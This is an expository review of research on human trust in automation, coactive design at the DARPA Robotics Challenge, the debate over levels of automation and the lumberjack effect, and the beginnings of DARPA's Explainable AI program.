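Hoffman developed the modes further in a 2017 book chapter, *A Taxonomy of Emergent Trusting in the Human-Machine Relationship*. By "emergent" he means that trust arises from the interaction of many processes as people work with a machine. In *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024), he contrasts this idea with lists of factors that influence trust and proposals for how designers can build it in. His view resembles the group's objection to treating autonomy as a widget. A designer can make a machine easier to inspect, but whether a crew comes to trust it appropriately also depends on their experience using it.

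John Lee himself has moved further toward this view. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) review recent research and conclude that designers should support the process of trusting by making automation responsive, rather than aim to maximize trust or even to calibrate it. Earlier researchers mostly pictured a person supervising a machine and deciding when to rely on it. Chiou and Lee think this leaves out how people influence the machine and how the two settle conflicts between their goals. They propose studying the situation the parties are in, the signals they exchange, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies they adopt.

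Responsivity is the ability to anticipate what the other party needs and respond usefully as the situation changes. It requires more than accuracy, because even a correct answer can do harm if it interrupts a delicate task. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee concede that critics find the relational view hard to make testable, and they offer five draft criteria for measuring responsivity, which cover the machine's ability, its attention to human needs, its collaboration, its grasp of context and its choice of priorities.

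Under the last criterion, the machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its user's goals when the two conflict. A machine could score well on this and still lose its user's trust, perhaps with good reason. The team searched the literature for evidence on the criteria, found 2,981 possibly relevant titles and selected 315 for priority review. They report substantial support for every criterion and no gaps. That is encouraging, but almost any large body of research would contain support for criteria this broad. The team plans an experiment with human participants, which would be a harder test.

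Researchers studying AI use both approaches. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues model how people judge a system's trustworthiness and stress that they need to judge it accurately, which is close to calibration. Dorton and colleagues, who worked with submariners, prefer naturalistic methods and argue in *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that trust depends on the people, the technology and the work together. Because their study is a case study, it illustrates this broader view but doesn't measure how much better the view predicts what people do.

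### The difficulty of testing a process

Other models of trust in automation share the weakness that Chiou and Jessica Lee concede. Poornikoo and Øvergård (2023), in *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences*, compared such models and found a tradeoff. Conceptual models help identify what causes trust, but they are hard to turn into measurements and test. Computational models are easier to test and predict better, but they cover only some of the causes and explain less. Hoffman's model is conceptual, and he defends its size by saying that the complexity of such systems cannot be reduced.

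In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two of the group's allies, had made a similar criticism of the use of "complacency" to explain accidents. They argued that such terms cannot be falsified and that they replace one label with another, when researchers should break a large idea into parts they can measure. The modes of trusting do break trust into parts, but some are hard to distinguish. In the 2009 version, a person with skeptical trust takes some of the machine's actions as possibly correct, and a person with antitrust may do the same while expecting other actions to be wrong. An observer who sees a forecaster check the radar could justify either label.

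Measuring trust as an attitude also has problems. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found many concepts, models and questionnaires, with very uneven checks on whether the questionnaires work. High scores may also be misleading. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. If they are right, how people revise their trust matters more than how much they trust the machine at first.

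Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues found that all the trust scales they reviewed treated trust as static and measured it after participants had finished their tasks. They recommend measuring it repeatedly, for example after individual trials or explanations. This would show whether trust moves in the right direction, and how quickly. But repeated ratings would not show that the modes exist, because they are still a series of levels, which Lee and See's theory can accommodate. A stronger test would use two groups who give the machine the same ratings for each task and condition, where only one group has actively probed it. Both groups would then face a new kind of failure. If they caught it equally often, active exploration would have added nothing that the ratings did not already measure.

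## Designing for interdependence, 2011 to 2018

Active exploration leaves the user to find out when a machine is reliable. The difficulty depends partly on the machine's design. An officer can hardly probe a receiver whose only lasting warning is behind a curtain. Several of the researchers who described the seven myths had been working on a design method that addresses this problem. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues introduced it as coactive design in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). Their *Coactive Design* (2014) explained the method in full and described how they had used it to win a robotics contest.

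Some robot designers had tried to improve on a fixed division of tasks by building systems that change the division during the work. Johnson and colleagues had built several of these systems and found it hard to decide what to change and when, because they could not easily predict how a change would affect the rest of the work. They also thought that dividing up tasks overlooks what people and machines do jointly. Coactive design therefore starts from interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during shared work.

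Some of this reliance is "hard", meaning that one party lacks something the job requires. A robot sent to fetch a soda may know where the refrigerator is and how to open it, but not have enough battery power for the trip. Other reliance is "soft", or optional, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft interdependence, though they offer this observation without data.

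Help can also create new needs. A blind person with a guide dog gains a navigator but now has to control where the dog goes. Automation creates new work for its users in the same way.

### Observability, predictability and directability

In coactive design, Johnson and colleagues set three requirements for people and machines that work together. Christoffersen and Woods had already proposed two of them for machines: people should be able to see what a machine is doing (observability) and redirect it (directability). Coactive design adds predictability, meaning that each party acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it. It also applies all three requirements in both directions, so a robot should be able to interpret its operator's signals and influence the operator, for instance with a warning.

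They illustrate the requirements with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When unsure, it sent a picture to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. The picture let the operator observe the obstacle, and the answer directed the robot. The operator could also predict that the robot would ask before going ahead.

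A designer should provide only as much of each of these qualities as is needed for the kinds of help the design is meant to support, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Interdependence analysis

Designers use interdependence analysis to work out what "enough" means in a particular job. The designer makes a table that breaks the job into tasks and subtasks, then lists the capacities each subtask needs, such as sensing an object, interpreting it, deciding what to do and acting. The remaining columns cover the possible arrangements of the team. With one robot and one operator, either the robot performs and the operator supports, or the operator performs and the robot supports. The designer then colors each cell, and the colors mean different things for the performer and the supporter.

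| Color | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can supply what the performer lacks |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The colors in a row show where the parties need each other. If the performer is red and the supporter orange, the task cannot go ahead without help. If both are yellow, help is optional but may prevent errors. If the performer is green and the supporter red, the performer has to work alone.

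For each kind of help the designer decides to support, the row shows who has to see what, who has to anticipate what, and who must be able to step in. These become requirements for the operator's display and the robot's software. Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing features to meet them will probably remain more art than science. The designer has to recheck the table after each choice, because a new feature can block help that was available before.

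### Picking up a hose

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Robotics Challenge to speed up the development of robots that could help after disasters. The first phase, in 2013, took place entirely in simulation. Twenty-six teams each controlled a virtual version of Atlas, a humanoid robot, in three tasks: crossing rough ground, driving a car, and attaching a hose to a spigot and turning on the valve. Each team had five 30-minute attempts at each task.

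DARPA varied details such as the position and color of objects without telling the teams in advance. It limited bandwidth and imposed a network delay of at least half a second to encourage autonomous solutions. The IHMC team, which included Johnson, chose to use more bandwidth and keep its operator involved.

The table below summarizes part of the team's analysis for picking up the hose.

| Capacity | Robot | Operator | What the team worked on |
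|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the hose | Cannot | Can, from the video | A virtual hose that the operator places over the real one |
| Carry out the footsteps | Can | Can add little, because of the delay | More reliable walking software |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Controls that let either one do it |
| Verify the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a view around the hand | A 3D model that the operator can view from any angle |

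A half-second delay is too long for an operator to help a robot keep its balance, so the team put a lot of effort into the walking software. The operator could easily recognize the hose, so the team decided not to write software for that. The robot still needed the hose's location to walk up to it, so the operator dragged a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the robot planned its steps from that. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid off the real one, and the operator dragged it back.

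The operator could position the hand by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm could not reach that position. The operator used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands. For the other 1 percent, the team kept a cruder method, moving the arm joint by joint, without which they would have failed three of the five hose runs.

They had also tried to automate the grasp by recording the robot's movements in a successful attempt and playing them back. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the operator had no chance to check it during playback. The team then let the operator preview each movement and go through the recording step by step. If the hand was in the wrong place, however, the operator could only abort and start a new recording. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step.

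In the contest, the team used an average of 10 such scripts per hose run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered each time. If any failure had ended the run, and failures were independent, a 10-script run would have succeeded only about 17 percent of the time.

IHMC won with 52 of a possible 60 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so falls do not explain the gap. Of the nine teams in the published results, IHMC ranked fourth for saving bandwidth and third for speed, so by the contest's measures, keeping the operator involved put it at little disadvantage.

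### Real robots and rival teams

The Trials, in December 2013, used real robots and had eight tasks of 30 minutes each. The operators worked out of sight of the robot, over a network connection that alternated between good and bad. In an account of the Trials, Johnson reports that IHMC came second and describes the difficulties of moving from simulation to hardware. IHMC came second again in the 2015 Finals. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) point out in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team finished first or second in all three phases.

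This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but other teams worked in similar ways. The Robot Report describes IHMC's approach in the Finals as a sliding scale of autonomy, in which the operator took over when the robot seemed stuck. It says the third-placed Carnegie Mellon team used a similar method. In the Trials, MIT's operators also controlled their robot through virtual models of objects. The teams also had different programmers and walking software, so the rankings don't show how much coactive design contributed.

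Li, Liu and colleagues asked the teams how much autonomy they had used and what had caused their errors. This approach is more direct, although the reports were voluntary and each team was describing its own mistakes.

### Doyle's Catch

The failed recording of the grasp is a small example of how something that works once, in the right conditions, may not work in slightly different ones. In a 2016 article, *The Risks of Autonomy*, David Woods named this general problem Doyle's Catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. The idea comes from *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), in which Alderson and Doyle observed that simulation and rapid prototyping had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions were idealized enough. Woods argues that real conditions are seldom so ideal, so the hard part of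 building an autonomous system comes after the demonstration.

Alderson and Doyle explain that making something work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work despite faulty parts and changing surroundings. The added complexity also creates new ways to fail. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, carried a backup flight computer in case the main one broke, but both ran the same software. On the rocket's first flight, a fault in that software crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer. The code responsible was left over from Ariane 4 and had no use in that phase of the flight.

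Woods uses "brittleness" to mean a sudden collapse at the edge of a system's competence. In the lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he writes that he has warned of it since 1987, and that people have played it down on the grounds that the next advance in AI or control theory would overcome it. This history is a reason to ask for evidence for that claim, but it does not show that the next advance will fail.

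Alderson and Doyle define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify the system, the property, the disturbances and how much change is acceptable, which helps show what evidence to ask for. "The robot can pick up a hose" leaves most of this unspecified. A testable version might be that Atlas and one trained operator can pick up the hose within 30 minutes, wherever it lies on the table and despite a half-second delay. This version also explicitly includes the operator in the system.

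Someone then has to test the claim in conditions the developers did not choose, as DARPA did, and record every time a person steps in. Testers should also go somewhat beyond the stated conditions to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses, and whether the operator can see the trouble coming. They also need to run enough tests, because a system that fails 45 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

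An average can hide the difficult cases, as it did with the hail program. Gill Pratt, who ran the Robotics Challenge before he joined Toyota, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* that most of the miles people drive are very easy and some are really hard. A self-driving car's total mileage therefore means little without its record on the hard miles.

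Robots can still do much more in demonstrations than they do in practice. *The physical AI deployment gap*, from the venture capital firm a16z, lists recent robots that can fold origami and handle playing cards, and says that almost none of this technology is in use. Brittleness may not be the only reason, since even a reliable robot can be too expensive.

Doyle's Catch also applies to the critics' evidence. IHMC's 52 points came from a simulation, and the detailed figures on how the operator and the robot shared the work come from only one of the simulation's three tasks. The team's second-place finishes with a real robot are better evidence that the approach works outside a simulation, though DARPA still set the tasks and time limits.

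### The costs of keeping people involved

*Coactive Design* acknowledges in a footnote that it does not directly address how to control the overhead of joint work. The analysis itself adds overhead, and designers have to revise it as the design changes. Each capacity needs four ratings with one robot and one operator, but 25 with five parties, because any of the five could perform the task with the other four in support. Johnson and colleagues say, but do not quantify, that the method saved them a lot of time. They had only nine months to prepare, and it helped them decide not to develop automatic hose recognition or obstacle avoidance. They also do not report how many hours they spent on the analysis.

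Johnson and colleagues also grant that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Measuring what the method adds would require giving similar groups of engineers the same robot and teaching the method to only some of them, which would be expensive. They cite their own 2012 experiment, but only as evidence for the weaker claim that design choices affect performance.

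This approach also takes up the operator's time. In an average hose run, the operator paused the scripts nine times and corrected them seven times. That is reasonable for a disaster robot, because a single success may be worth a skilled person's full attention. A company that wants one person to oversee 50 warehouse robots could not work this way.

The Robotics Challenge moved people out of a dangerous place while keeping them involved in the work. Sometimes the purpose is to remove them from the work as well, as with distant spacecraft or the Navy's plans for smaller crews. Interdependence analysis is still useful here, since each row of the table where the machine needs help identifies a capacity that engineers have to build. But they cannot determine from the analysis whether building it is worth the money.

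The ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues wrote that hose-recognition software "would never be as reliable as the human", but a team filling in the table today would probably rate the robot higher. As machines improve, more of the performer cells turn green, and the argument for keeping an operator comes to depend on soft interdependence, where help is optional. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that AI developers should build in the ability to work well in a team, which would make optional help easier to give and receive. The Robotics Challenge could hardly measure how much that help is worth when a machine can already do the job alone, because its robots were unreliable.

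## The dispute over levels of automation, from 1978

Levels of automation are the steps on a single ordered scale from fully manual to fully automatic operation. Describing a system by its level is an older and far more popular method than interdependence analysis, which needs a new table for every job. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlling undersea robots. It has ten levels, and the table paraphrases seven of them.

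| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the task. A machine can help gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out, and its level of automation can differ at each stage. For example, a hospital computer might make a diagnosis automatically but leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

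### A braking system on both scales

Suppose a car has a simple emergency braking system. Its radar scans the road, and its computer keeps calculating how soon the car would hit something. The system sounds an alarm two and a half seconds before a predicted crash. One second before, it brakes, unless the driver is already steering away or accelerating.

On the 1978 scale, the alarm is roughly level 4, because it suggests one action, braking. The braking itself is level 6 for an alert driver, who has a second and a half to prevent it, but closer to level 7 for a driver looking at a phone. The four-stage model describes the system more neatly. Gathering and analyzing information are fully automatic, the driver and the computer share the choice of action, and the braking is automatic once it starts.

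After the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of automation, Bradshaw and colleagues added seven reasons of their own. The table shows how each reason applies to the braking system.

| Objection to levels | The braking system |
|---|---|
| They treat different kinds of work as equivalent | The alarm leaves the driver to judge the danger and the brakes do not, yet both get a number on the same scale |
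| Their order is not consistent | Cruise control runs for hours, but only when the driver switches it on. Emergency braking lasts a second, but starts by itself. Neither is clearly higher |
| Autonomy depends on the context | Hard braking may prevent one crash or, with a truck close behind, cause another. The level is the same |
| They make simultaneous activity look sequential | The driver may already be braking when the system steps in |
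| They leave out teamwork | The level does not show whether the driver can anticipate the braking |
| They are not centered on people | A clear alarm and a baffling one have the same level |
| They give designers too little guidance | "Level 6" does not tell an engineer how many seconds before a crash to brake |

The objection about order is the most damaging, because a scale without an order has no levels. The objection about different kinds of work is a fair criticism of the 1978 scale, but the four-stage model already separates the alarm from the brakes. Most of the other objections amount to saying that a level leaves a lot out, which is true of any single number. A car's horsepower helps predict how fast the car will accelerate, even though it doesn't describe the brakes. Levels could be useful in the same way if they helped predict how well people perform.

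### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), describe the lumberjack effect, a trade-off they named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They expect more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but to make things worse when it fails. They also expect more automation to reduce situation awareness, which is people's knowledge of what is going on in the system.

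Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two others had looked for this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level, or help at a later stage, as more automation. They conceded that nobody can rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one. This is much of the objection about order, but none of the 18 experiments required that comparison.

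Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
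|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, though those for workload and awareness are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Awareness rose with automation in two of the 11 experiments that measured it.

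The trade-off looked steeper in six experiments where the machine went from supplying information to choosing actions, as the braking system does when it goes from sounding the alarm to applying the brakes. In these experiments, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her coauthors therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they might have to take over. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the same team. The other four did not measure performance after a failure.

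The ranking method also ignores the size of an effect, and it counts an experiment as evidence of no relationship even if the experiment was too small to detect one. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

### Experiments in nuclear plant simulators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the trade-off would hold for experts doing complex work. They reanalyzed four simulator studies from the nuclear industry, which they present in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) as steps on a "road to disillusionment".

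In the first study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classifications from records of how many automatic devices had been active, for how long, and how often operators had stepped in. Different formulas gave such different answers that Jamieson and Skraaning could have justified almost any classification. This is strong evidence against using one number to describe the automation of a whole plant, where hundreds of devices start and stop independently, but weaker evidence against using levels for a single device.

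In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. They had not used such extensive automation before, so they should have been likely to lose track of the plant. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews, and identified 17 probable cases of this. After experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

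The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures. In a French simulator, people worked more efficiently when the procedures were more automated. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how they handled failures, their awareness or their workload. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone, and they did not have to use the software.

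The last and most important study is Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews each worked through four scenarios, with a different degree of procedure automation in each. A scenario began with a half-hour test of the pressure relief system, during which one valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing a second valve, and needed to do so quickly when another fault disturbed the plant and again when the reactor shut down automatically.

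The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automated procedures will be less aware and handle the failure worse. Jamieson and Skraaning instead found that the crews' awareness scores rose with automation, and they found no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected mainly that a valve had failed and the procedure software had not, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation that people rely on. Jamieson and Skraaning later explained that the stuck valve also kept the software from moving on to the next step. The crews therefore had to cope with automation that could not do its job, although it never gave them wrong instructions.

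The objection to the awareness measure is more convincing. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The rise in awareness scores may therefore show only that the operators understood which readings were important.

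Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment could not test the whole trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. The crews reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect would predict.

Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios to increase statistical power and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They gave little weight to the crews' complaints, which could reflect unfamiliarity with the software or dislike of it. But when eight professional crews say that a tool makes it harder to follow their plant, a designer should probably take them seriously regardless of response times.

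### The 2018 special issue

The two sides had already argued about levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had published a scale of levels with Mica Endsley in 1999, wrote the opening paper. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed several criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. He wanted to improve the levels by adding a description of how people respond to each one in normal and abnormal conditions.

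In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the four-stage model and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley defended levels more modestly. According to Kaber's summary of her paper in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), she thought levels were useful but wanted a broader model that treated the level as one factor alongside the interface and the way people interact with the system.

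Jamieson and Skraaning argued for discarding levels in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They examined the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Performance improved with more automation in only one, which used airline pilots, and none found a loss of awareness. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three per condition. Under the meta-analysis's ranking method, experiments that small will often count as showing no effect.

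Their evidence from practice is better. They quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had based their automation policies on rigid levels. Several gave these up after some experience, because pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in many combinations. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where the speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

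Kaber was reluctant to abandon levels without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a better model does not make a poor one trustworthy, and that keeping the poor one discourages people from looking for a replacement. But they accepted that the 2014 results could support predictions about simple work.

Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed that designers use interdependence analysis instead of asking how much to automate. Sheridan, whose scale had started the dispute, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

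By 2019, Kaber treated most of these proposals as compatible. He recommended using levels to sketch a system, then coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes. This makes some sense, since designers need to know each party's abilities to fill in an interdependence table, and they may not know them early on. But it reduces levels to a rough first description, and Kaber does not cite a project that followed his sequence.

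### Levels for cars

The most widely used levels today are those for cars, which the standards body SAE International first published in 2014. They run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when alerted. At level 4, the driver doesn't have to take over as long as the car is in the conditions it is designed for. Researchers have since proposed levels for AI agents too.

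Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the SAE scale excludes lane-keeping assistance and emergency braking systems like the one described above, although both act on the car's speed or direction. They doubt that a scale with this gap can guide design or regulation.

Kaber's complaint is about safety. He wanted the driver to do more at level 3, including monitoring the road and the system. In his 2019 slides, he warns of a paradox in which cars take over the easy hazards first, drivers get less practice, and their ability to handle moderately difficult hazards may decline faster than engineers can automate the response. He does not estimate how fast drivers would lose skill or how fast engineers could automate the response.

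A car's level of automation also does not reliably indicate how hard its driver is working. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found partial automation pushed drivers' workload away from a suitable level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

But drivers and regulators can use SAE's levels to determine whether someone has to keep watching the road. The difference between levels 2 and 3 is important for that reason, even if it doesn't predict how well the person will watch.

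### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve raised the question of what an automation failure is. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. They propose three categories, which van Paassen (2024) summarizes before offering a different classification. In an elementary failure, an isolated part of the automation breaks down. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but act on bad data from a sensor, or conflict with another automatic system. An interaction breakdown occurs when the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides what mode the machine is in.

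These distinctions help in judging experiments. The failure on the *Royal Majesty* was systemic, so an experiment in which the automation suddenly switches off would not reproduce the crew's problem. One of the fifteen commentaries on the paper sorted the failures used in experiments on automated driving into the three categories and found only two that used a systemic failure.

Several other commentators question the purpose of the classification. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Erin Chiou doubts that it will directly help anyone prevent failures and sees benefits in allowing more than one definition. Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the field's main job is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that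 it would be better to first find out how automation tends to fail.

Endsley defended the lumberjack effect in her commentary. She agreed with most of Wickens and colleagues' criticisms, but unlike them, she accepted the stuck valve as a realistic kind of failure. She argued that more automation makes trouble more likely without making it certain, so a few experiments that find none cannot refute the effect. She cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation as evidence from outside the laboratory.

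The list shows that experienced crews can lose track of their aircraft. But it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented trouble, so it cannot show whether the risk grows with the degree of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the lumberjack model makes a general prediction, and that its defenders should show that the prediction holds in realistic settings or modify the model.

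Skraaning and Jamieson opposed levels but still disagreed with David Woods, another of the commentators. Woods wrote that his colleagues were stuck in "stale frames". Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they could not tell whether his commentary was nonsense. They also complained that much of the writing by Woods and Dekker contains rich stories but few ideas that an experiment could test. This is a fair criticism of the "laws", but an odd one to make about automation surprises, which researchers have produced in flight simulators.

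Both sides have conceded some points. Wickens and colleagues agree that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they say its relevance to such work is an open question. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens reduced the four stages to two, assessing the situation and acting on it, and said that making automation more transparent can lessen the harm when it fails. If so, a designer cannot predict the harm from the degree of automation alone, which is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2013. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that their original experiment may have been too small to settle whether automation affects response times.

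Researchers still disagree about whether levels of automation can predict anything useful about expert work. A fairer test would give enough professional crews procedure software that sometimes recommends a wrong step, at several degrees of automation, and measure their performance before and after the error. Skraaning and Jamieson reported in 2024 that they were studying systemic failures in nuclear simulators, starting with whether such failures cause operators trouble at all.

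## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2015 to 2021

The autopilots and procedure software in these disputes followed steps that engineers had programmed, so someone could usually work out why a machine had acted as it did. A machine-learning program instead adjusts itself to fit a large number of examples, and even its developers may not be able to tell why it gave a particular answer. DARPA began planning a research program on this problem in 2015, the year its Robotics Challenge ended, and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit.

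### What DARPA wanted for users

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016. Explainable AI methods are meant to let people understand why an AI system does what it does. DARPA wanted them to help end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

The program used "end users" to mean people who depend on a system's output but did not build it. One example was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate and often raises false alarms. Another was a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous vehicle on future missions, including some its designers never planned for. The operator needs to know the vehicle's competence envelope, which an explanation of a single decision cannot provide.

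David Gunning, the program's manager, briefed bidders the next day and listed the questions users should be able to answer (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Two were why the system did one thing and why it didn't do another, much like the questions Woods and Sarter had heard from airline pilots. These call for a local explanation, an account of why a system produced one output. Users should also know when the system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it, which requires a global explanation, an account of how the system works in general. The last question was how to correct the system's errors. DARPA regarded giving users that ability as an ideal that most systems would not reach.

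DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions that a person can follow, but it is often less accurate than a deep neural network, whose answer comes from a huge number of small calculations. Gunning showed the trade-off as a graph, with several kinds of model scattered along a downward slope. He labeled the explainability axis "notional" because nobody had measured explainability. The program was to produce a range of methods so that future developers could choose their own balance between the two.

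### Three strategies and the saliency map

DARPA suggested three broad ways to make machine learning more explainable.

| Strategy | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep explanation | Modify a neural network, or add to it, so that it learns explainable features or produces explanations | A second network writes a sentence about why a photo shows a woodpecker |
| Interpretable models | Use a kind of model whose structure people can follow | A short list of if-then rules |
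| Model induction | Experiment on a finished model from outside and build a simpler model of its behavior | A causal model built by adding and removing things the system might be reacting to |

A saliency map is a widely used kind of explanation that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. Suppose a network gives a photo a score of 0.93 for "woodpecker". One simple way to make the map is to cover one small patch of the photo at a time and run the network again. If covering the bird's head lowers the score to 0.40, the head gets a bright color. If covering a branch lowers it only to 0.92, the branch stays dark. Other, faster methods use the network's internals to calculate how sensitive the score is to each part of the image.

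*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a progress report, describes at least two teams using such maps. Oregon State University applied them to software that played strategy games, and Raytheon BBN applied them to a system that answered questions about pictures.

The bright patch shows a user where the evidence was, but the user can't tell from it which feature the network responded to, such as the red spot on the woodpecker's crown or the shape of its head. The map is also a local explanation, so the user would have to look at many maps, including some for wrong answers, to get an idea of when the network fails. Raytheon BBN planned to combine its maps with written reasons, similar cases and arguments against the other possible answers.

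Written reasons have a different weakness in that they may not describe what the classifier used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), shows a network that labels a bird a downy woodpecker and gives as its reason that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. This is a good reason to call it a woodpecker, but a network trained to write such sentences could produce this one even if the classifier had relied on the tree trunk behind the bird. DARPA's call even suggested using stories to "rationalize" plausible explanations of what a system had done.

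### The twelve teams

DARPA chose 11 teams to build explainable systems. Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million a year per team, which would total $35 million to $88 million for all 11 over four years. Each team was to include specialists in machine learning and user interface design. Five teams worked on analyzing data such as images and video, three on autonomous systems, and three on both.

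A twelfth team, led from IHMC, worked on the psychology of explanation. Its core members were Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

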